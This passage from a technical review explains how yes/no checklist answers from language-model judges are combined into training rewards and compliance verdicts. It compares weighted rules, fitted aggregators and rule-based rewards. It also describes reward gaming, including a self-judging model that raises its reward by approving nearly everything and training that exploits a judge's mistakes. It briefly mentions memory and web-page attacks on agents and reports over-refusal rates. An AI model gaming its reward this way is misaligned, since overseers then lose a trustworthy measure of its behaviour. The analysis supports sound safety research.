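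Chen and colleagues use the difference because they consider the absolute probabilities unstable and expect a fixed cut-off on them to produce many false alarms. These probabilities also leave out doubt about whether each condition holds, because each condition enters as true or false. A judgment that the data is confidential therefore has the same effect whether it was borderline or certain.

The researchers compared ShieldAgent with a method close to all-must-pass, in which GPT-4o checked every rule and rejected an agent's behaviour if it found any violation. The test set had 3,110 records of agent behaviour, half of them safe. The unsafe ones came from attacks that altered the agent's memory or the web pages it visited.

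| Method | Attack on | Accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject on any violation | Agent's memory | 82.0% | 18.1% |
| ShieldAgent | Agent's memory | 90.4% | 5.6% |
| Reject on any violation | Web pages | 81.6% | 15.0% |
| ShieldAgent | Web pages | 91.7% | 4.0% |

The large drop in false alarms fits the argument that a strict "and" over many imperfect answers rejects too much. But the weights may not be the only cause. ShieldAgent also checked only the rules relevant to each action, used specialised tools and drew on examples of earlier successful checks. Any of these could have made the individual answers more accurate.

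Neither evaluation measures calibration. Kang and Li report ranking and detection rates, while Chen and colleagues report accuracy, false alarms, the share of violated rules the system identified, and cost. The training methods also give little reason to expect calibrated results. ShieldAgent's training penalty disappears once the difference between the two worlds has the correct sign, so it does not push a probability of 0.6 towards the actual frequency. R²-Guard can learn its weights from simulated category scores, with a text labelled unsafe whenever the highest score exceeds 0.5. Because a formula produces these labels, they contain no information about how often real texts are unsafe. In one of Kang and Li's examples, the rules raised a prompt's probability of being unsafe from 0.48 to 0.63. This change may well improve the ranking, but checking whether 63% of prompts with that score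 are unsafe would require labelled prompts.

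## Combining answers into a training reward

Weighted rules can rank texts well without giving calibrated probabilities, and training may need only a good ranking. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each reply a reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded replies more likely. Many published formulas for combining checklist answers are meant for this kind of training, even when their results lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities.

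### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

The refusal rule comes from a policy that sorts requests into three groups by the reply they should get. Someone who asks for malware should get a hard refusal, with a short apology and a clear statement that the assistant can't help. Someone who asks how to harm themselves should get a soft refusal, which also acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help. A harmless request should get a full answer even if it sounds alarming, like "How can I kill a Python process?"

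To turn this policy into a reward, Mu and colleagues wrote 21 checklist questions, which they call propositions. A language model fine-tuned only to be helpful answered each one, and its token probabilities for "yes" and "no" gave the question probability. They chose this model because it identified disallowed content more precisely. Fifteen of the questions apply to hard refusals.

The reward also uses the probability that a reply belongs to each of five classes: ideal, acceptable but flawed in style, unacceptable, illogical, or disallowed because of its content. The answers to the yes/no questions define each class. For example, an ideal hard refusal apologises, declines and has none of the listed faults. To calculate each class's probability, the procedure multiplies the probabilities of the answers that define it, then divides the result by the sum of all five products.

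Suppose the products for one refusal are 0.81 for ideal, 0.09 for acceptable, 0.02 for disallowed and zero for the other two classes. They add up to 0.92, so dividing by the sum raises the ideal class from 0.81 to 0.88 without any new evidence about the refusal. The missing 0.08 may belong to combinations of answers that fit none of the classes, or it may come from treating the answers as independent when they are not. In both cases, the division distributes it among the classes in proportion to their products. Products a tenth as large would also give 0.88, although they would suggest that the reply fits none of the classes well. No step uses labels, so the 0.88 is not evidence that 88% of such refusals are ideal.

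For a hard refusal, the fifteen question probabilities and five class probabilities make twenty numbers. Their weighted sum is added to the score of an ordinary reward model, which has learned from human comparisons how helpful a reply is:

R_total = R_helpful + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is one of the twenty numbers and wᵢ is its weight. The helpfulness score rewards good answers to harmless requests, which the checklist covers only roughly. But that score did not separate good refusals from replies with disallowed content, so the weights had to separate them.

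### Fitting the weights to rankings

The team fitted the weights on synthetic replies, four for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, a model wrote one ideal refusal, two with randomly chosen faults such as a judgemental tone, and one reply with disallowed content. The policy's rules put the four in order. For every pair in which one reply should rank above the other, the fit then minimised a hinge loss:

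loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse reply) − R_total(better reply))

The loss is zero once the better reply scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 1.0 to a refusal and 2.5 to a reply that supplies malware. If the checklist part adds 1.0 to the refusal and subtracts 1.0 from the malware reply, the totals are 2.0 and 1.5. The order is right, but the gap is only 0.5, so the loss is 0.5 and fitting continues to adjust the weights. If the checklist part adds 2.0 to the refusal instead of 1.0, the totals are 3.0 and 1.5, and the loss is zero.

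The loss depends only on the difference between the totals of replies to the same prompt, so a total of 3.0 doesn't correspond to any particular frequency of compliance. Totals of 103.0 and 101.5 would also give a loss of zero. So would 30 and 15, because the loss doesn't penalize a lead that is far too large. The weights also compensate for one helpfulness model, and a different model would need different weights.

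Mapping the totals to the range from 0 to 1 would not solve the problem. The team chose the mix of good and bad replies, so the training data don't show how often real replies comply. The rankings came from the rules, and the team used the checklist judge, among other filters, to confirm that each synthetic reply had the intended traits. If the judge mistakes sarcasm for an apology, the same mistake can enter both the twenty numbers and the ranking they are supposed to reproduce.

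A reward can rank replies well even when the judge gets most questions wrong. Mu and colleagues tested judges of four sizes. The largest was comparable to GPT-4, and the others used about 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% of its training compute. The table shows each judge's average accuracy on the questions and its ranking errors on held-out synthetic replies. A ranking error is a comparison in which the total reward put a worse reply above the ideal one.

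| Judge | Accuracy on questions | Ranking errors, hard refusals | Soft refusals | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The smallest judge was wrong on more than half of the answers, yet the reward built on it misranked only 5.2% of the hard refusals. This is possible because the reward uses fitted weights. If a judge gives polite replies a 0.6 probability of being insulting and rude replies 0.8, it is wrong about every polite reply, but a negative weight on that probability still gives polite replies the higher reward.

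The accuracy figures come from 518 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, question by question. They also tuned the judge's prompts on this set, so the figures may be optimistic. The averages also hide extreme results on individual questions. On whether a reply contains threatening language, the extra small judge was right 2.9% of the time and the small one 97.6%. Threats are probably rare in the set, so judges could get roughly these scores by always answering "yes" and always answering "no", respectively.

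The large judge did better. It was right 98.3% of the time on whether a reply declines, 90.9% on the apology, 91.2% on judgemental language and 96.9% on disallowed content. But if these errors were independent, it would get all four answers right for only about 79% of replies.

### What the trained models did

To test the reward, the team trained three large models on helpfulness data. One used only this data, one also used human ratings of safety, and one also used the rule-based reward. Researchers on the team then judged the models' replies without knowing which model had written them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages before it.

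| Training | Free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based reward balanced safety and helpfulness better than human feedback did, mainly because the model refused fewer harmless requests. The model trained with human feedback was still safer. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection, an automatic check found 99.8% of its replies free of disallowed content, compared with 96.0% for the rule-based model and 69.3% for the model trained only for helpfulness.

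Some of the over-refusal came from how the team collected the human ratings. Their first human-feedback model refused every harmless request in the test, because only a third of the harmless prompts had come with a refusal as an example of a bad reply. The team added more such examples and retrained the model. A better-balanced set of ratings might have narrowed the gap further, so the result does not show that checklists beat human feedback in general.

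In their automatic tests, Mu and colleagues converted each question's probability to yes or no, using a threshold chosen on the hand-labelled set. They then applied simple definitions to these answers instead of using the reward as a verdict. For instance, a refusal had ideal style only if it had no incorrect element. A compliance team could reuse a training checklist this way, but it would get a verdict without a probability.

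The team also tried setting the weights by hand: 1 for the ideal class, ⅓ for acceptable, −⅓ for both unacceptable and illogical, and −1 for disallowed. The refusal in the earlier example would get 0.88 + 0.10/3 − 0.02 = 0.89. In another version they multiplied all the weights by ten, which would give the refusal 8.9. The checklist part ranks replies identically in both versions, but in the second it has ten times as much influence relative to the helpfulness score.

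The appendix table with these results appears to have its safety and over-refusal columns swapped in most rows. As printed, it shows that the model trained with human feedback almost never refused harmless requests but often gave disallowed content, which is the opposite of what the main text describes. The rows for hand-set weights also match the text only when the columns are swapped. However, two rows for models trained on outdated safety data match only as printed, so swapping the headings would not fix the whole table. The figures below are for medium-sized models and follow the text.

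| Weights | Free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Ideal style in hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

Hand-set weights made the models safer but more likely to refuse. At the smaller scale, they barely affected style, probably because the helpfulness score outweighed them. Fitting the weights gave a better balance and took only a couple of minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts per type of reply were enough for a low ranking error.

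OpenAI's announcement, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, says that the company developed and applied rule-based rewards. The Decoder's news report, *Rule-Based Rewards*, says that OpenAI described the method as part of its safety measures since the launch of GPT-4, including for the smaller GPT-4o mini. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a form of training based on whether the reply is safe rather than whether the request should be answered or refused. This changes what counts as a good reply, but it does not imply that OpenAI gave up rule-based rewards, because a checklist could score replies under either approach.

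### Rewarding the share of questions passed

A simpler reward is partial credit with equal weights. Dash and colleagues generate a checklist for each prompt, have a judge answer every question, and use the share of favourable answers as the reward. Early in training, a model may rarely satisfy a whole instruction, so an all-must-pass reward would give most of its replies zero and provide little training signal. Partial credit gives a reply that meets three requirements a higher reward than one that meets none.

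The drawback is that incomplete replies also earn a reward. Dash and colleagues work out when the benefit outweighs this drawback. Their target is the strict verdict, which is 1 if a reply meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and they ask which reward gives a training update closer to the one the strict verdict would give. For any given reply, this means comparing each reward's expected squared difference from the strict verdict.

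Averaging reduces the random part of this error. If the judge answers "yes" to a question with probability μ, the variance of its answer is μ(1 − μ), which is at most ¼. For K questions with independent errors, the variance of the share of "yes" answers is at most 1/(4K), or 0.0625 for four questions. If the errors always occurred together, averaging would not reduce the variance.

For a reply that meets every requirement, the checklist is guaranteed to do at least as well as a holistic verdict if the judge recognises a met requirement at least as often as it recognises a fully compliant reply. For a reply that fails somewhere, the guarantee requires

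m² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

where m is the expected share of "yes" answers and q is the probability that a holistic judge rejects a non-compliant reply. The left side is an upper limit on the checklist's squared error. The right side is the holistic judge's squared error, because a bare verdict is off by 1 when it is wrong and by 0 when it is right.

Suppose a reply fails one of four questions, and the judge is right 90% of the time on each. The judge answers "yes" with probability 0.9 for each of the three met requirements and 0.1 for the failed one, so m = (3 × 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.70. The left side is 0.49 + 0.0625 = 0.5525, so the guarantee holds only if the holistic judge catches at most 44.75% of such failures, fewer than the 50% a coin toss would catch. This condition is much easier to satisfy when a reply fails more of the checklist.

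| Requirements failed, out of four | Expected share of "yes" | Guarantee holds if the holistic judge catches at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 85% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 93% |

More accurate answers don't help with near misses, because the problem is using partial credit in place of a strict verdict. A judge that never errs gives the reply with one failure exactly 0.75, and the squared error of 0.5625 is slightly worse than before. A longer checklist increases the error further. With ten questions, one failure and the same 90% accuracy, the expected share is 0.82, and the checklist does better than the holistic judge only if the holistic judge catches no more than 30% of failures.

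The Brier score averages the same squared difference that this argument uses, so the result is relevant to compliance verdicts as well as to training. However, the argument compares the checklist with a holistic judge that answers only yes or no. A holistic judge that gave the same non-compliant reply a 0.4 probability of compliance would have a squared error of 0.16, far below the checklist's 0.49.

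Dash and colleagues measured the judges' error rates on IFEval, a test of instructions that code can check exactly, such as how many bullet points to write. The smaller of their two judges, with 20 billion parameters, recognised 87.3% of met requirements when it used a checklist, but accepted only 47.7% of fully compliant replies when it judged holistically. The checklist's advantage is large, though part of it may come from a difference in what was judged. In one example, the instruction asks for two science fiction books. The code checks only that there are two items, while a holistic judge might reject *1984* as political fiction.

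The checklist had a much smaller advantage at catching failures. The same judge rejected 71.7% of unmet requirements with the checklist and 66.2% of non-compliant replies with the holistic verdict. If these rates held for a reply that met three of four requirements, the expected share of requirements judged met would be 0.73 and its square 0.53. The holistic verdict would average 0.34, which is closer to the truth.

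The paper reports that a related condition, which covers only the bias from partial credit, held for 81.5% of replies with either judge. With the larger judge's rates, a failing reply can meet this condition only if it fails every requirement. The other 18.5% must therefore have met some requirements but not all, and these are the replies that partial credit treats differently from a strict verdict.

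Training still worked well. A 7-billion-parameter model started at 73.9% on IFEval and reached 84.2% with checklist rewards from the smaller judge and 85.0% with checklist rewards from a 120-billion-parameter judge. Using exact rule-checking code as the reward raised it to 88.9%. Code also scored the results, so the gains reflect actual compliance and not just a judge's opinion. With the holistic reward, the model reached 80.8% using the smaller judge and 85.6% using the larger one, so splitting added 3.4 points with the smaller judge and made no clear difference with the larger one.

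The quality of the questions mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. After 200 training steps with the smaller judge, the model reached 75.1% with checklists it wrote itself, 82.4% with checklists from a stronger model, and 85.9% with the true requirements as the questions. With the stronger model's checklists, replacing the smaller judge with the larger one added 1.6 points.

### When a model judges its own replies

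In a variant called Soft-SVeRL, the model in training is also the judge, so no separate judge model is needed. The model can then raise its reward by writing better replies or by becoming a more lenient judge. Without safeguards, it became more lenient, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this failure always-yes collapse. A judge that approves nearly everything is not calibrated and cannot rank replies, so the reward is high but no longer measures compliance.

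The researchers added several safeguards. They also trained the model as a judge, on answers with known labels and on recent replies that it had labelled itself. The model counted a requirement as met if at least 75% of its repeated verdicts were "yes", and as unmet if at most 37.5% were. They penalised "yes" answers on replies that had failed the checklist as a whole. With three verdicts per question and known labels only, the score was 75.6% after 100 steps under the better of two penalty settings. Adding recent replies raised it to 76.3%, and asking for eight verdicts instead of three raised it to 77.0%. These gains are small compared with those from an external judge, although the external-judge runs were longer.

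The collapse is an extreme case of a wider problem. Dash and colleagues point out that a judge calibrated on a held-out set must also be reliable on the replies the model currently writes. Training changes those replies and favours the ones the judge overrates. A fixed external judge can't become more lenient, but the model can still learn to exploit its mistakes. A team that recalibrates a judge before training therefore needs fresh labels on the trained model's output before relying on the judge's probabilities again.

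### Letting the judge combine the answers

The judge can also combine the answers itself. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using checklists for medical and scientific questions. In explicit aggregation, the judge answers each question and a formula computes the weighted share of items the response satisfies. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole checklist, with each item marked by importance, and rates the response from 1 to 10. The explicit version gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and items about avoiding a common mistake 0.9.

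One of their examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The checklist has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one about a common mistake, and their weights add up to 5.3. A response that meets everything except the essential item about the safe dose would score 4.3/5.3 = 0.81, even though the instructions for writing these checklists define a medical response as invalid if it lacks an essential item.

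*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this effect compensation, because easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. It describes an alternative called conjunctive grouping, where a group of criteria earns credit only if all of them hold. If the two essential items in the medical example formed one group, a response that missed the dose would lose the credit for both, and its score would fall from 0.81 to 3.3/5.3 = 0.62. A strict rule would still need a condition outside the weighted average, because optional items should never make up for an unsafe dose.

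A judge that rates the response as a whole can account for such dependencies without a formula. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results this way, and describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle. On 1,000 held-out medical conversations, a model trained on plain 1-to-10 ratings scored 23.9%. The score was 31.7% when the judge was given a reference answer, 35.9% when it was given a checklist generated from reference answers, and 34.8% when people wrote the checklist.

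These results suggest that part of a checklist's benefit comes from writing the requirements down, whether or not the judge gives a separate answer for each one. The results are only indirect evidence about the judges, since they measure the models that the judges helped to train. For the main medical results, GPT-4o-mini both provided the training rewards and graded the final responses, so a trained model could score higher by learning that judge's preferences. There is also no more reason to treat the ratings as probabilities than there is for the weighted sums.

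The probability of a "yes" to each question could replace the yes/no answer in a weighted sum, but the effect may be small. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) argues that confident judgments are so close to 0 or 1 that the reward behaves almost as if the answers were binary. Probabilities may be more useful for combining several judges. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model with five different judges and found that the results varied substantially with the choice of judge. Averaging the judges' scores did not beat the best single judge, but giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out replies on which the judges strongly disagreed did. This method can work without calibrated confidence, as long as the more confident judge tends to be right.

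### Recording the answers and fixing the rules

Fitted weights and overall ratings make it hard to see why one reply got a higher reward than another. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) proposes storing all the answers and combining them with fixed rules. A language model picks the topic of the user's request from ten categories and answers nine yes/no questions about the request and the reply, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the reply is a refusal. Eight hand-written rules turn these into one of five verdicts, ranked from helpful compliance down to harmful compliance. If two replies to the same request get different verdicts, the one with the higher-ranked verdict becomes the preferred reply in the training data.

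Anyone with the stored answers can recompute the preference without calling the model again. The researchers also checked the rules with a solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, and confirmed that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same answers. The ten topics and nine yes/no questions allow 5,120 combinations, and the system abstains on the 476 that no rule covers. For example, it would abstain on a good answer to "Why is cyanide poisonous?" if the model classed the topic as chemistry, because the user has neither asked for instructions nor given an educational, historical or fictional context.

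The solver cannot check whether the stored answers are true. Suppose a student adds that the question is for a toxicology course. An informative reply then counts as helpful compliance and a refusal as unjustified, so the informative reply is preferred. If the model wrongly records that the student wants step-by-step instructions, the informative reply counts as harmful compliance and the refusal as justified, so the preference reverses. An auditor could trace the reversal to that one wrong answer, which would be much harder if the model gave only an overall verdict.

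Such errors are common. Six people labelled 200 requests. On whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions, the model agreed with the labellers 76.4% of the time where they had a clear favourite answer. All 43 of its errors on this question were "yes" answers, each of which could make a harmless request look dangerous. For eight requests, the model gave no usable answers and instead refused or offered support. All eight were among the 22 requests marked as both harmful and about self-harm, so a compliance system could fail most often on the requests where it is most needed.

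Lyu and Rahmani trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 465 preferences produced in this way. After training, it refused 40.8% of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, down from 45.2%, and 85.0% of toxic requests, down from 86.1%. They also had the same language model judge the replies holistically. The two methods disagreed on 93 of the 443 pairs where both gave a preference. The model trained on the rule-based preferences refused 5.1 percentage points fewer harmless requests than one trained on the holistic preferences, with no detectable difference for toxic requests.

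This is modest evidence for the rules. The researchers drew the pairs from the rule-based system's own selection, and they detected refusals by matching phrases near the start of each reply, without checking whether the other replies were safe or useful. The records make a preference reproducible, but it still depends on which model supplied the answers. When the researchers replaced the language model that answered the questions about the requests with another, 46 of the 465 preferences reversed and 10 disappeared.

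As in ShieldAgent, the stored answers don't record how certain the model was. Rule-based rewards keep the judge's uncertainty but obscure it in a weighted sum. Recording each question's probability would preserve both the uncertainty and the audit trail, and would let a team try a different aggregator later without rerunning the judge.

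## Fitting the combination to labelled verdicts

A team that stores its question probabilities can also fit an aggregator, a small statistical model that uses them to predict whether a text complies with the whole rule. People judge whether each text in a sample complies, and the team fits the model to their verdicts. The team no longer has to assume that the requirements are independent, because the verdicts show how often texts with similar answers comply. Mu and colleagues also fitted weights, but their hinge loss used only rankings, so the totals can't be read as probabilities.

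### Logistic regression

The usual starting point is logistic regression on the log-odds of the answers:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b + Σᵢ wᵢ × ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

P is the probability that the text complies, pᵢ is the probability for question i, and the labels determine the intercept b and the weights wᵢ. With a single question, this is Platt scaling.

Fitting minimises the log loss, which is −ln P for a text that complies and −ln(1 − P) for one that does not. If P is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a text that complies and 2.30 for one that does not. Over many texts, the average loss is lowest when the predictions match the actual frequencies, so minimising it favours calibration as well as good ranking.

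Take the refusal with probabilities of 0.97 for declining clearly (D), 0.90 for the apology (A), 0.95 for not criticising the user (N) and 0.98 for being free of disallowed content (F). Their log-odds are 3.48, 2.20, 2.94 and 3.89. Suppose that the fit gives weights of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 and an intercept of −4.5 (all invented). Then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = −4.5 + 0.4 × 3.48 + 0.6 × 2.20 + 0.5 × 2.94 + 0.6 × 3.89 = 2.02

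and P is 0.88. The product of the four probabilities was 0.81 and the minimum 0.90.

The fit can correct several faults at once. If the judge is too lenient overall, the fit lowers the intercept. If two questions are near-duplicates, they can share the weight that one of them would have had, whereas multiplying the probabilities counts the same doubt twice. But the model only adds up its inputs, so it can't represent a question that matters only when another has a certain answer. For the clause about users who mention self-harm, the team should therefore first calculate the probability that the clause holds, then enter it as a single input.

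Researchers have used this method for other kinds of classification. In *CHiLL* (2023), a language model extracts features from clinical notes, and a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights makes the prediction. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) does the same with yes/no features, and uses logistic regression because its weights show how much each feature contributes. The weights are harder to interpret when questions are related, because weight can shift from one question to another without changing the predictions much.

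### When one breach is outvoted

Logistic regression has a serious weakness with strict rules. Log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1, so very confident answers to three questions can outweigh a near-certain breach on the fourth. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes this effect, called compensation, in weighted sums. The table applies the invented weights to refusals that the judge is 99% sure contain disallowed content. The last column is for a different model, explained below.

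| D, A, N | F | Logistic regression | Product | Minimum and product as inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 0.97, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 each | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 each | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The judge's uncertainty about disallowed content is the same in the last three rows. Only its confidence about tone and clarity changes, yet the predicted probability of compliance rises from 0.04 to 0.96. More labels may not fix this if few of the labelled refusals are polite, clear and harmful.

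One remedy is to use the log-odds of the minimum and of the product as the inputs:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b + u × (log-odds of the minimum) + v × (log-odds of the product)

With b = 0, setting u to 1 and v to 0 gives the minimum, and the reverse gives the product, so fitting u and v to the labels can show where the truth lies between the two. The table's last column uses 0.5 for both. The team can also add either input to the original model, but if the separate questions keep large weights, they may still outweigh a breach. The plain logarithm of the product also works. It is 0 when every requirement is certain to hold and negative otherwise, so confident passes cannot offset a breach.

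Another remedy is to keep essential requirements outside the sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets a response's whole reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly satisfied. A probability of zero would be too extreme, because the judge is sometimes wrong about a breach. Capping P at the lowest recalibrated probability among the essential questions is better, since a text can't be more likely to satisfy the whole rule than any one part of it.

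The team should test whichever model it chooses for this fault. Aich and colleagues define "failure score retention" as the largest share of its score that a response can keep after failing exactly one core criterion. The team can run an equivalent test by setting each essential question in turn to 0.01, with the others at 0.999, and checking the output. With the invented weights, the model returns 0.96 when the question about disallowed content is set to 0.01, and above 0.99 when the question about declining clearly is.

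### LLM-Rubric

*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024), an early system of this kind from Microsoft, predicted how satisfied people would be with conversations between a user and an IT support assistant. Eight of the nine questions on its checklist cover naturalness, whether the sources could answer the user's question, whether claims have citations, whether the citations support them, whether better sources were available, redundancy, conciseness and the number of turns. The ninth covers overall satisfaction. The answers are on a scale of 1 to 4 (1 to 3 for the number of turns) rather than yes or no.

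The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers each question in a separate prompt, and the system records the probability of every permitted answer. These probabilities go into a small neural network with two hidden layers, which the paper calls a calibration network. The researchers did not rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, so that the network could learn to rely less on a question when the judge put much of its probability on outputs that were not permitted answers.

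The network predicts how a particular annotator would answer. The 24 human annotators used the scale very differently, so each layer multiplies its inputs by W + Wᵃ, where W is the same for everyone and Wᵃ adjusts for annotator a. The output is a probability for each score. If an annotator has a 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 chance of giving 1, 2, 3 and 4, the predicted score is the probability-weighted average, 2.9. Training first uses the annotators' answers to all nine questions, then concentrates on overall satisfaction.

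For training data, the team generated 250 conversations and had three annotators rate each one. After a quality check, 741 completed questionnaires remained, about 31 per annotator. They tested the network on conversations left out of training and on 223 real conversations between the assistant and 13 of the annotators. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the predicted satisfaction score, where lower is better, and its correlation with the actual score.

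| Prediction based on | Generated: RMSE | Correlation | Real: RMSE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in the training data | 0.82 | – | 0.82 | – |
| Judge's overall answer, unadjusted | 0.856 | 0.182 | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Judge's overall answer, recalibrated | 0.801 | 0.198 | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| Judge's answers to all nine questions, recalibrated | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.422 | 0.350 |

The last two rows show how much the extra questions add. Both methods use the same kind of network, the same human labels and the same adjustments for each annotator, and differ only in which of the judge's answers they receive. Recalibrating the overall answer alone was barely better than guessing the average, while adding the other eight answers roughly halved the error.

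The size of that gain is uncertain because the errors and correlations in the last row are inconsistent. If ratings have a standard deviation of s, predictions with a correlation of r can't have an RMSE below s × √(1 − r²). The error from guessing the average puts s at about 0.82, so a correlation of 0.40 on the generated conversations implies an RMSE of at least 0.75, but the row gives 0.396. The correlations may be averages over smaller groups of ratings, which could explain the mismatch. All nine questions did better on both measures, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

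The table measures prediction error and ranking, not calibration. Hashemi and colleagues checked calibration separately, and the full network did well, with a smoothed ECE below 0.05 for each of the four scores. But they report this only for the generated conversations and only for the network with all nine questions. The result shows that a fitted combination can give calibrated probabilities, but not that splitting the question improved calibration.

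The researchers also removed parts of the system and retested it on the real conversations. Without the adjustments for each annotator, the RMSE rose from 0.422 to 0.601. Leaving out the judge's overall answer raised it to 0.554, which suggests an overall verdict is worth keeping as one of the inputs. Leaving out the question on whether claims had citations raised it to 0.573, but leaving out the one on redundancy made no significant difference.

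Better answers would help more than a better way of combining them. When the network also received the annotator's own answers to the other eight questions, its correlation with satisfaction on the real conversations rose from 0.35 to 0.72. The judge's raw answers on redundancy, conciseness and the number of turns had almost no correlation with the annotators' answers. The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is an old model, and a current one might answer better.

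A compliance team would also have to decide whose verdict to predict. The network estimates what each annotator would say, and Hashemi and colleagues suggest averaging the estimates for trusted annotators. For a legal search, they instead suggest taking the highest score, so that lawyers review any document that at least one of them would consider relevant.

### RocketEval's reweighting

RocketEval's basic version averages the question probabilities from a small judge, and another version learns from labelled scores. Because each prompt has its own checklist, Wei and colleagues fit a separate model for each prompt. They use extremely randomised trees, a method that averages many decision trees with partly random splits. Unlike logistic regression, a tree can learn that a low answer on one question means a low score whatever the other answers are, if the labelled examples include such cases.

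With few labels, a fitted model can easily do worse than a plain average, so the final score blends the two:

score = (1 − α) × average of the question probabilities + α × fitted score

The value of α depends on how widely the labelled scores are spread. It is 1 if they are spread evenly over the whole scale and 0 if they are all the same. On a ten-point scale, α is 0.30 if half the responses have one score and half have another. For yes/no compliance labels, the same formula would give an α of 0.14 when 98% of texts comply, so the result would be close to the plain average.

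Reweighting helped more with ranking models than with judging individual replies, though neither test measured calibration. When the judges compared two replies, reweighting raised agreement with people's preferences for five small judges and lowered it for eight, mostly by about a point or less. When the judges ranked 12 language models by average score, the rank correlation with human preferences rose for eight of the 13 judges and stayed the same for five. The largest gain was from −0.36 to 0.85, for a judge with one billion parameters.

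The fitted weights also show that a question's predictive value can differ from its importance. In one example, a seven-question checklist covers a student-style problem about the stresses in a pressurised cylinder. Equal weighting would give each question 0.143, but the question on radial stress got 0.296 and the one on the inner radius only 0.069. Wei and colleagues explain that the radius is fundamental but easy to get right. A question that nearly every response passes does little to predict the score, so it gets a low weight even if failing it would ruin the answer. On a compliance checklist, the question about disallowed content could get a low weight for the same reason if violations are rare in the labelled sample.

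### Weights without labels

Some methods set weights without any human verdicts. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a method developed at Meta for choosing the better of two responses. A language model writes questions after seeing eight sample responses, and splits any question that more than two of those responses satisfy. The system discards questions that repeat others or favour a weaker model's responses over a stronger one's. It stops after 15 rejected proposals, by which time the average checklist has grown from about 7 questions to about 20.

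The weighting scheme comes from a limit on how often the checklist picks the wrong response. Each question casts a vote of +1 or −1. Its edge μ is its average vote in the right direction, so a question that is right 75% of the time has an edge of 0.5. With w for the list of weights, μ for the list of edges and Σ for the covariance matrix of the questions' errors,

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−½ × (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw))

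The numerator grows when useful questions have more weight, and the denominator grows when heavily weighted questions make the same mistakes. If all m questions have the same edge, error variance σ² and correlation ρ, and equal weights, this becomes

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−m μ² / (2σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

If twenty questions are each right 75% of the time (μ = 0.5, σ² = 0.75) and their errors are independent, the upper limit on the error rate is 4%. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.2, the limit is 50%, and adding more questions of the same kind cannot bring it below 43%. The actual error rate could be much lower, but these limits show how quickly correlated errors cancel the benefit of a longer checklist.

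The weights that minimise the limit are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, but finding μ requires labels. Shen and colleagues instead use weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where **1** is a list of ones. This method, called whitening, converts the answers into uncorrelated scores with equal variance and then weights them equally, assuming there is no reason to trust one more than another.

Suppose three questions have equal variance, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is uncorrelated with either. Whitening gives them weights in the ratio 0.75 : 0.75 : 1, so the correlated pair gets 60% of the total weight, compared with 67% under equal weighting. As the correlation approaches 1, the pair's share falls only to 59%, although two copies of one question should together get 50%. Whitening therefore reduces double counting but does not remove it. Without labels, it also cannot distinguish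 questions that agree because they make the same mistakes from questions that agree because both are right.

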